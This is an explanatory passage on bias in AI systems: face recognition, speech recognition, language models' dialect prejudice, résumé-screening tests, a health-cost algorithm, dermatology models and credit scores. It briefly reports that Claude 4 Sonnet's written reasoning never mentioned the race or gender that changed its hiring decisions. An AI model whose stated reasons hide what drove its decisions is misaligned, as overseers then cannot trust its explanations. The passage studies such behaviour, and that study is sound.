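The laboratory's report measures errors but does not examine the data Cognitec used to train its software. It therefore does not support the Saudi newspaper Okaz's statement that the laboratory had traced the bias to training data with far more White British faces than others. Too few examples of a group can raise a model's error for that group, but other causes could produce the same results.

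Poor photographs probably did not cause the gap in this test. The laboratory photographed all the volunteers with the same kinds of camera and retook blurred pictures. More importantly, Idemia's software made no mistakes on the same images at a suitable threshold, so the images contained enough information to tell everybody apart. Very little of Cognitec's error can therefore be noise, as Chen and colleagues use the term, and most of it must come from how the company built or trained its software.

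Image quality may matter much more in police work. Inspectors found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Custody photographs also vary in quality. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2* cites a review that found a "sizeable portion" of Scottish images from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face recognition. Poor pictures can also widen the gap indirectly. If they lower the scores of true matches, police have a reason to lower the threshold, which produces more false matches for Black women than for anyone else.

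Cognitec's software gives higher similarity scores, on average, to pairs of different Black women than to pairs of different White men. This difference exists before anyone chooses a threshold, so the threshold can't be its original cause, though it determines how many people are affected. Raising the threshold makes the difference in false positives harder to see, but a difference in missed matches then appears.

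Software age is a more plausible explanation. Police last upgraded the Cognitec algorithm in 2021, and the newer Idemia software did far better. But the newer software may have had a better design, more training images, a more balanced mix of faces or all three, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of design and data. Newer systems can also still have a large gap, since one of the best systems of 2025 had a 358-fold difference.

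Of these tests, NIST's results for Chinese algorithms are the best evidence for under-representation as a cause of bias. The developers probably had many more East Asian faces to train on, and their algorithms did not show the usual disadvantage for East Asian people. However, the companies being compared may differ in other ways.

A general shortage of Black faces in the training data doesn't explain the Cognitec results by itself. Black men would then be expected to have high error rates too, but at a threshold of 0.8 their rate was close to that of White volunteers. The data might have had too few Black women in particular, as the public collections did in 2018. At lower thresholds, Black men did have about three to four times as many false positives as White men, so a general shortage could also be part of the cause.

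Cognitec could test this by retraining the same software with different shares of Black women, as Larrazabal and colleagues did with women's chest X-rays, and running it on the laboratory's photographs again. If the gap shrank as their share rose while the total number of images stayed the same, under-representation would be at least part of the cause. Otherwise, collecting more faces would be the wrong remedy.

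## Tests of speech and language models

A system trained on language can serve a group badly because its training data has too little of the group's own speech or writing, or because the data has plenty of text about the group but much of it is prejudiced. More data of the same kind should help in the first case but not in the second.

### Speech recognition across accents

Speech recognition software turns speech into text. Researchers measure its mistakes by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. As with face recognition, people rarely disagree about the right answer.

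In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and White Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was equally large when people from both groups said identical phrases, so the errors came from differences in pronunciation and not just in vocabulary or grammar. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) attributes such gaps mainly to training recordings dominated by White speakers of standard American English. This explanation is plausible, but tests of finished products can't confirm it.

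In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models and larger collections of recordings had solved the problem, as many developers expected. They used 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either American or southern British, with the minority accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

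The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had an error rate 10 points higher on that accent than on American English. In the other, the gap for Irish English grew with each of the latest releases and returned to its long-run average of about 9 points with the newest system, from November 2025.

These results are weaker evidence of stagnation than they may seem. With only 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a slow improvement could go undetected. Choosing the worst accent in each set also makes the gaps larger than they would be for a typical minority accent. The largest setback, a rise of 65 points in the error rate for one Ugandan accent, was between two companies' products and not between versions of the same one. It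 came in going from a version of OpenAI's Whisper to MMS, which Meta built to cover more than 1,000 languages.

Metzger and colleagues explain more convincingly why such setbacks go unnoticed. The developers' technical reports describe 61 evaluations on sets of English recordings, and only 12 accounted for accent diversity. A large collection can also contain very little accented speech. VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, has 29 hours of accented English among its 1,800 transcribed hours, too few to affect the average much.

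Similar gaps appear in tests on conversations. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested recent systems on 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 English accents. Even systems with good average results had a large gap between the accents they handled best and worst. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four systems on conversations between nurses and home-care patients. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on software that writes nurses' notes, all four did significantly worse for Black patients. The largest differences were in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping.

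### Languages and dialects with little text

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in huge collections of text, mostly from the web. Many languages have little text on the web. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model did better in English than its average across the African languages. Performance tended to rise with the amount of text available. Wolof, which has very little, had some of the weakest results, while Zulu and Hausa were in the middle. In one test, models did about as badly in Yoruba as in Wolof, although Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers.

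A lack of text may not be the only reason models do poorly in some languages, because languages also differ in grammar. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports that models do poorly on languages that, like Wolof, have little text and complex word forms. It also describes MERLIN, a training method that raised scores on a mathematics test in African languages by 12.9 percentage points. MERLIN combines several training techniques, so gathering more text is not the only possible remedy.

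A shortage of text in a language can also perpetuate itself. Developers use language identification software to sort web pages before training. *AfroScope* (2026) found that if a language was not in the software's training data, the software tends to label it as a related language that was. A developer who relies on the software may then miss what little text exists in the unlisted language.

African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, is scarce in training data even though the United States produces an enormous amount of text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts the dialect's share at 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. This is partly because the filters developers use to clean web text remove it disproportionately often.

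*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six language models would continue a text in the dialect it began in. All six tended to give higher probability to continuations in standard American English. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". A model could behave this way because its training data contained too little of the dialect or because it had learned to treat the dialect as a mistake.

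### Prejudice against a dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for separating these explanations. The researchers adapted a technique from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' character. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated each into standard American English. They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers also tested unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because real speakers differ in their topics as well as their grammar.

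The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Americans had chosen the same words for African Americans in surveys in 1933 and 1951. The models' associations were much more positive when the researchers asked directly about African Americans. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest associations were all positive for the group but all negative for the dialect.

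The dialect also affected the models' decisions about hypothetical people. The models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In trials where the only evidence was a tweet, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they favoured a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases like this, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size.

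Unfamiliarity with African American English doesn't explain the models' prejudice against its speakers well. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects, such as Appalachian English, nor one against non-standard spelling and grammar could account for it. Larger models predicted text in the dialect better, yet they had stronger negative associations with its speakers. If under-representation were the cause, one would expect the prejudice to weaken as the models learned the dialect better.

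Hofmann and colleagues think the models picked up the prejudice from web text, including text that mocks the dialect. This is an inference, since they did not retrain a model without such text.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in later models, which associated negative traits with the dialect, and more strongly when the prompt named it. Additional training on matched examples reduced the average difference for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time. The improvement did not hold consistently when the model was given both dialects together, as it might be when comparing two job applicants.

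### Stereotypes about age and gender

Stereotypes are usually hard to check for accuracy, but those about age can be checked against official statistics. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared the US census with nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. Women consistently appeared younger than men online, although the census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

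Some of the age gap between women and men in online images is real. Women in photographs on the film website IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, based on the celebrities' dates of birth, which reflects inequality in the industry. But Google Images showed men in sales as older than women, although the women were older in every census year the researchers examined. The census figures cover whole industries, so the researchers could not make the same comparison for each occupation.

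The more strongly GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, associated a social role with men, the more strongly it associated that role with old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 roles). Eight other language models gave similar results.

Whether this counts as algorithmic or societal bias depends on the model's purpose, as with the label "hired" in a company's records. The text may accurately represent what people publish, but it misrepresents real workers, an error that census data could correct.

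Guilbeault and colleagues then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, older men received the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. The differences in scores were small. Each extra year of age raised men's scores by 0.04 points more than women's, or 1.2 points out of 100 over 30 years.

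### How a paired-résumé test works

Employers can ask general language models to assess applicants, although these models, unlike Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, have not learned from one company's hiring records. Researchers test these assessments with a method that economists developed to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more replies than those with distinctively Black names.

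Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models:

1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each job, they invented four applicants, each with an education, a work history and an age.
3. They made two copies of each application, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name.
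4. They showed each copy to the model separately, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a telephone interview.
5. They counted the pairs in which the two copies received different answers.

The gap between the two groups is then:

gap = (pairs with a "yes" only for the White name − pairs with a "yes" only for the Black name) / all pairs

GPT-3.5 favoured the White name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the other name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The name made no difference in the remaining 94% of pairs. If names had no systematic effect, the 1,396 pairs where the answers differed would split roughly in half, and a split this uneven would be almost impossible. Gao and colleagues set the models to choose their most probable answer every time, which removes most of the random variation.

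Researchers have used the same idea with other models, outputs and signs of group membership. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The study relied on the large number of résumés, rather than exact pairs, to make the groups comparable.

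In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details of real companies to the instructions. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for résumés that differed in names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words.

| Test | Models | Output | Race | Gender |
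|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Ranking | White names favoured in 85% of tests | Female names favoured in only 11% of tests |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score out of 100 | Compared with White men, Black men 0.3 points lower and Black women 0.4 higher | Women 0.5 points higher |
| Karvonen and Marks | Seven or more, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Interview or not | Black candidates favoured by up to 12 points | Women favoured, generally by less |
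| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Interview or not | White names favoured by 2.1 points | Men favoured by 1.9 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Models from 2024 to 2026 | Interview or not | No clear gap, or Black names favoured by up to 3.0 points | No clear gap, or women favoured by up to 5.8 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini | Salary estimate | Inconsistent | Men 1% to 3% higher |

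### Why the tests disagree

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same jobs and instructions, and only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured White or male applicants. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. But GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model in the test, so its result is weak evidence about 2023 models in general. Results also varied between models from the same company. A small version of Meta's Llama favoured Black names by 3 points, while a larger and slightly newer version had no significant racial gap.

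Differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for scores and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for interview decisions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two other résumé tests, both of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

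Karvonen and Marks show how much the instructions matter. They told every model not to discriminate, and with simple instructions the gaps were close to zero. After they added a description of Meta's company culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning before deciding. It came back when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

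Deleting Meta's statements about wanting people from all backgrounds left gaps of similar size, which suggests the statements were not the main cause. Part of the explanation may be how many applicants are close to the threshold. A slight preference changes few decisions if the model accepts or rejects nearly everyone, and more if many applicants are close to the threshold. In the test by An and colleagues, Black men scored only 0.3 points below comparable White men. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, this reduced their chance of passing by 1.4 percentage points.

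Bias can also depend on the kind of output. A salary estimate may be a forecast of what someone will earn, and women earn less on average, so a model that has learned about the pay gap could give women lower figures even if it rates them as equally suitable. This would be societal bias, and it could occur even in a model that invites more women than men to interviews.

Keita and colleagues changed the applicant's description as well as gender. One version of a résumé described an "understanding" woman who was a "people manager", and the other a "technical" man who was a "technical lead". An employer might reasonably pay these two people differently. When the researchers used the same descriptions for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Where they detected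 this effect, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the original gap.

Wilson and Caliskan report that matching names by frequency in a different way can change which race the models favour in most tests. They first chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population. Some of the apparent racial bias may therefore be a response to rare names. Black applicants would still be disadvantaged in practice, because their names are rarer in text, but the cause would be closer to under-representation than to prejudice.

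The kind of job seems to matter less in some tests than in others. An and colleagues found similar patterns whether a job had many or few women, and whether it had many or few Black workers. But Wilson and Caliskan cite a Bloomberg investigation in which GPT-3.5 ranked Black women top for software engineering jobs in only 11% of tests, and retail was the only career in which no group was at a disadvantage. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from information technology, so their results may not apply to other fields.

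A test that only compares résumés with men's names to résumés with women's names can also miss a change in score that names of both kinds cause. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names. One model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when the résumé had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none, and another gave a well-qualified applicant a higher score with either kind of name.

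### How later training changes the answers

A chatbot's answers depend on more than the text it learned from. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer usually trains it further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. The developer may also train the language model to follow safety rules, and can add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, to each conversation.

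Training a language model on human feedback can hide an association without removing it. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained this way. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.2 to 1.0. For words associated with African American English, it hardly changed, from −1.1 to −1.0. The researchers suggest that the people giving feedback recognise and reject open racism, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach models to treat African American English and standard American English equally.

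Training on preferences can add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models tended to give lower scores to text in African American English. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would steer it further towards standard English.

Preference training might also reverse an association. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why later models favour Black and female applicants. Wilson and Caliskan's results fit this idea, since they tested embedding models trained mainly to match documents, not to give answers that people approve of. But the models in these tests differ in many other ways, including their training text. A better test would give the same résumés to one model before and after its preference training.

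Google's Gemini is a clear example of over-correction. In February 2024, its image generator answered requests for historical figures with images such as Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms. Google stopped it from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The training images can't have been the main cause, since photographs of German soldiers from the 1940s overwhelmingly show White men.

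Asking a model to explain its decisions doesn't reliably reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

They had more success by changing the model's internal representations of the text. The researchers averaged these lists of numbers for examples with different racial signals and found the direction u in which the averages differed. They then shifted every list v to the midpoint b along that direction:

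new v = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender. In the four openly available models they could edit, this usually reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. Developers can use the method without knowing where the bias came from, which they often can't find out.

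### What a paired test can and cannot show

In a paired test, two copies of a résumé have the same qualifications, so a consistent difference in the model's answers must come from whatever the researcher changed. Real hiring records rarely support such a firm conclusion, because applicants from different groups often differ in education and experience too.

The changed detail may signal more than race or gender. Keita and colleagues point out that a name also suggests education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs." shows that a woman is married. Karvonen and Marks faced a similar problem when they used colleges to signal race, since colleges also differ in prestige. They had built their internal edit from examples that signalled race in other ways, but it still greatly reduced the gap between applicants from historically Black and mostly White colleges. The models were therefore probably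 treating the college as a proxy for race.

A paired test also can't show what causes the effect. A model might favour White names because Black names are rare in its training text, because the text contains prejudice, or because the text accurately describes whom employers hire. A preference for Black names might come from later training or from the employer's instructions.

The size of the gap also does not predict the effect on real hiring. A model could treat otherwise identical applicants the same and still select few Black applicants because it gives a lot of weight to something they have less often, such as an unpaid internship. This could be indirect discrimination, and a test that changes only names would miss it. A recruiter may also overrule the model, or the employer may remove names before using it.

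An employer can get closer to an answer by running a paired test with its own instructions, job descriptions and past applications, then comparing the model's selection rates for the real applicants. A vendor's test under different instructions is much less reassuring, because a description of the company changed the results substantially in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

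## Records of medical and lending decisions

Outside testers see only how a system responds to the cases they prepare. Researchers with access to a hospital's or credit bureau's records can compare each real person's score with what happened to them afterwards. They can then check whether people in different groups with equal scores had similar outcomes, which is the calibration check from the COMPAS dispute. The result depends heavily on which outcome they use.

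### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually, they also had the algorithm's inputs, the label it was trained on and the patients' later medical records.

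Health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) gives that figure for this one algorithm, but the estimate covers all such tools.

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

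Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same scores.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Medical costs in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The scores predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function, so the difference wasn't only in how many diagnoses doctors had recorded.

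The algorithm's maker had trained it to predict total medical spending, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. They do on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share to emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor, and that patients' distrust and doctors' prejudices also contribute. They cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

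### Changing the label

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

A corrected algorithm can't be expected to produce that figure, because the simulation used the number of conditions patients actually turned out to have, which no algorithm knows in advance. The simulation also replaced White patients only with Black patients, so it never brought in a sick White patient from below the threshold.

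A second test better shows what a different label would do. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, again without race, and changed only the label. For each model, they then looked at the highest-scoring 3% of the patients they had held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
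|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model became somewhat worse at finding patients with high costs and better at finding sick ones. Because everything else stayed the same, the change of label must have caused the difference.

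More records of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have shown the same lower spending on Black patients. The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national dataset of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined cost with health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, without adding race or changing the training method. They planned to include further improvements in a later version of the algorithm. The 84% reduction comes from the maker's records and does not measure how many more Black patients later received help.

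Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

As with the label "hired", the type of bias depends on what the label is supposed to measure. Cost is an accurate label for finding expensive patients but a biased one for finding patients who need help, and the programme aimed to do both. However, Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management doesn't reduce costs overall and mainly works by preventing medical crises, so a measure of health seems closer to the programme's real purpose.

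### Patients missing from skin-image data

The care-management records included plenty of Black patients, but collections of skin images often include very few people with dark skin, according to the review of the main public datasets in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (2025). For *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) looked for a public dataset suitable for comparing skin tones. The best they found, Milk10K, has images of 5,240 skin lesions, only six of which are in the darkest of its six skin-tone classes.

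Several reviews have found that skin-diagnosis models do worse on darker skin. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) combined results from six studies that reported accuracy by skin type. The average AUC, which measures how well a model ranks diseased lesions above healthy ones, was 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin.

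Tjiu and Lu recommend more diverse training data, but a comparison of finished models can't show that a lack of it caused the gap. The mix of diseases also differs by skin tone. Frederickson and colleagues explain that acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on the palms, the soles and around the nails, makes up a larger share of melanomas in people with darker skin. A model trained on few such melanomas may do badly on them whatever the patient's skin tone.

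According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), Daneshjou and colleagues tested dermatology models on a diverse set of images with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. The models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on targeted examples reduced the gap, as one would expect if the original data had too few such cases. According to the review, however, balancing the data by demographic group is not enough, because the mix of diseases, the type of image and the method of confirming diagnoses also matter.

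Frederickson and colleagues report a different result for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in December 2025. They tested it on images of 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone groups, with the two darkest classes merged into one, and found no systematic decline in performance on darker skin. Given only a magnified image, the model correctly identified whether a lesion was malignant 63% of the time in the darkest group and 55% in the lightest.

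This is weak evidence that newer models have solved the problem. The model was right only 56% of the time on a set that was about half malignant, which is close to chance, so its accuracy had little room to drop in any group. With 92 lesions per group, each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points. The darkest group consisted almost entirely of people from the second-darkest class, so the test provides hardly any evidence about the darkest skin.

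Even counting who is in a dataset is difficult. Many researchers use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) compared this and other scales with colour meter measurements and concluded that Fitzpatrick type is not a proxy for skin tone. The Monk scale was better at revealing differences in a melanoma model's scores. A dataset that looks balanced on one scale may therefore be unbalanced on another.

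Missed diagnoses may add to the problem. A laboratory can confirm a diagnosis only if a doctor has removed tissue from the lesion, which doctors do mainly when it looks suspicious. If doctors overlook more cancers on dark skin, those cancers will be missing from the confirmed images or recorded as harmless. Collecting more images the same way would not correct this.

### What makers report about medical devices

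A hospital usually can't retrain an AI product it wants to buy, so it relies on published tests. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Most of the studies (392) gave the number of patients by sex, age or race. Only 77 gave both the size of the groups and the product's performance for each, and only eight did so by race or ethnicity. Studies of chest X-ray products reported results by group more often than studies of most other products, but only 24 of 79 did so. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include such results than older ones.

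Walston and colleagues show how much an overall figure can hide. In tests of one chest X-ray product, the average true positive rate was 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Suppose that 100 patients have a disease, 47 of them women, and the product misses 16. If all 16 are women, the true positive rate is 66% for women and 100% for men. In general, if a group makes up a share x of the patients with the disease, its lowest possible rate is:

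lowest possible rate = 1 − (1 − overall rate) / x

An overall rate of 84% is possible even if the product misses every case in a group that makes up 14% of the patients, as Asian patients do in a typical dataset. This is an extreme possibility, and nothing in the review suggests it has happened. But experiments with chest X-rays have found that models can do worse on a sex that is underrepresented in the training images, so buyers have reason to ask for separate figures for each group.

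Many studies are also too small to provide reliable figures for each group. Walston and colleagues calculate that a study needs at least 139 patients with the disease from each sex to estimate a true positive rate of about 90% to within five percentage points. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 2,800 patients in total. Of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined, 14 may have been too small.

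Reports to regulators have similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that of the 691 AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 1995 and 2023, only 4.5% had published demographic characteristics and 8.7% a bias assessment. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives much higher figures for 168 devices authorised in 2024: patients' sex was reported for 43.5% and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%.

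Reporting may have improved, but the reviews also seem to have counted differently. The earlier review found 49 devices with a bias assessment that covered sex, but lists only 31 as reporting any demographic characteristics.

The newest count, by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers all the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Nine of the trials reported results by group, three of them by race or ethnicity and none by language. Some trials excluded groups by design, such as the 42% of heart device trials that excluded pregnant women. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

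These numbers understate how much testing exists. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials through links on the FDA's pages and found three for radiology devices, but Walston and colleagues found hundreds of published studies of radiology products, some sold only in Europe. Most of those studies measured accuracy, not whether patients benefited. The surveys also count only what makers and researchers disclose, so they can't show whether any particular device is biased. A maker may have tested its product on each group without publishing the results.

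### Outcomes for rejected applicants

The care-management researchers avoided the problem of selective labels because every insured patient had medical records, whatever the algorithm's score. Rejected loan applicants have no repayment record, so researchers who study lending can't avoid the problem. Many analysts leave these applicants out, which can distort a comparison between groups because the people a bank accepts are not a random sample of those who apply.

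In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied US mortgage applicants by linking the credit reports of 50 million anonymised people from 2009 to 2017 to property records and information about lenders. The credit reports did not record race, so they estimated it from names and addresses, and grouped everyone except non-Hispanic White people as "minority". Some people will be in the wrong group, which probably makes the measured differences between the groups smaller than the true ones.

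The first method looked at applicants' other loans. More than 90% of applicants had at least one, such as a credit card or car loan, and their credit reports showed whether they fell at least 90 days behind on it within two years. Among people who got a mortgage, falling behind on other loans was closely related to falling behind on the mortgage. The method assumes that this relationship is similar for rejected applicants, who don't have a mortgage to pay. It also leaves out people with no other credit, about whom lenders know least.

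The second method used the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Regulators regularly examine each bank's record, and banks lend more in these areas shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If a bank makes ten extra loans and has three extra defaults, the default rate among these applicants is about 30%. Blattner and Nelson compared banks with and without an upcoming examination in the same places at the same time, so local economic conditions shouldn't explain the difference.

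This method shows what happens to applicants close to the threshold, but not to those far below it. To cover everyone else, Blattner and Nelson had to assume that default risk follows a bell curve within each group.

### Thin credit files

A credit score estimates a person's risk of default from their borrowing history. Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, was less informative about disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

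They then tested whether the scoring model or the data was responsible. They built their own models from the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants, 23% of whom belonged to minorities. Fitting a separate model to each group made no meaningful difference, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight, whether the model was a simple logistic regression or a more flexible one with 219 variables.

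Either change could have fixed the problem at the invented bank from the earlier example, which misjudged young people with no credit file. The real data, by contrast, covered more than 80,000 minority applicants but contained too little information about each of them. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the gap was mostly noise, so the remedy is to collect more information about each person rather than to add more people.

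Thin credit files, which record few loans or only a short history, are a large part of the explanation. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less informative about people who had defaulted before, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have a serious default on file.

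Blattner and Nelson estimated how much these differences matter by dividing applicants into nine types by the thickness of their files, their past defaults and whether they had held a mortgage. Differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. The calculation is rough, as they acknowledge, partly because a whole group's AUC is not simply the average of the AUCs of the types within it.

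The rest of the gap was mainly among people with no past defaults. Among them, a first default was harder to predict for those from disadvantaged groups. One possible reason is that they borrow more from lenders who don't report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans to test this, but the gap didn't shrink. Another possibility is that their incomes are less stable, so a job loss or other shock is more likely to make them miss payments. Longer credit histories would not make such shocks much easier to predict.

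### What better credit data could achieve

A noisy score harms creditworthy people even if it is right on average. A sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score and relies more on the average for similar applicants. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, with the score as the only information about the individual:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

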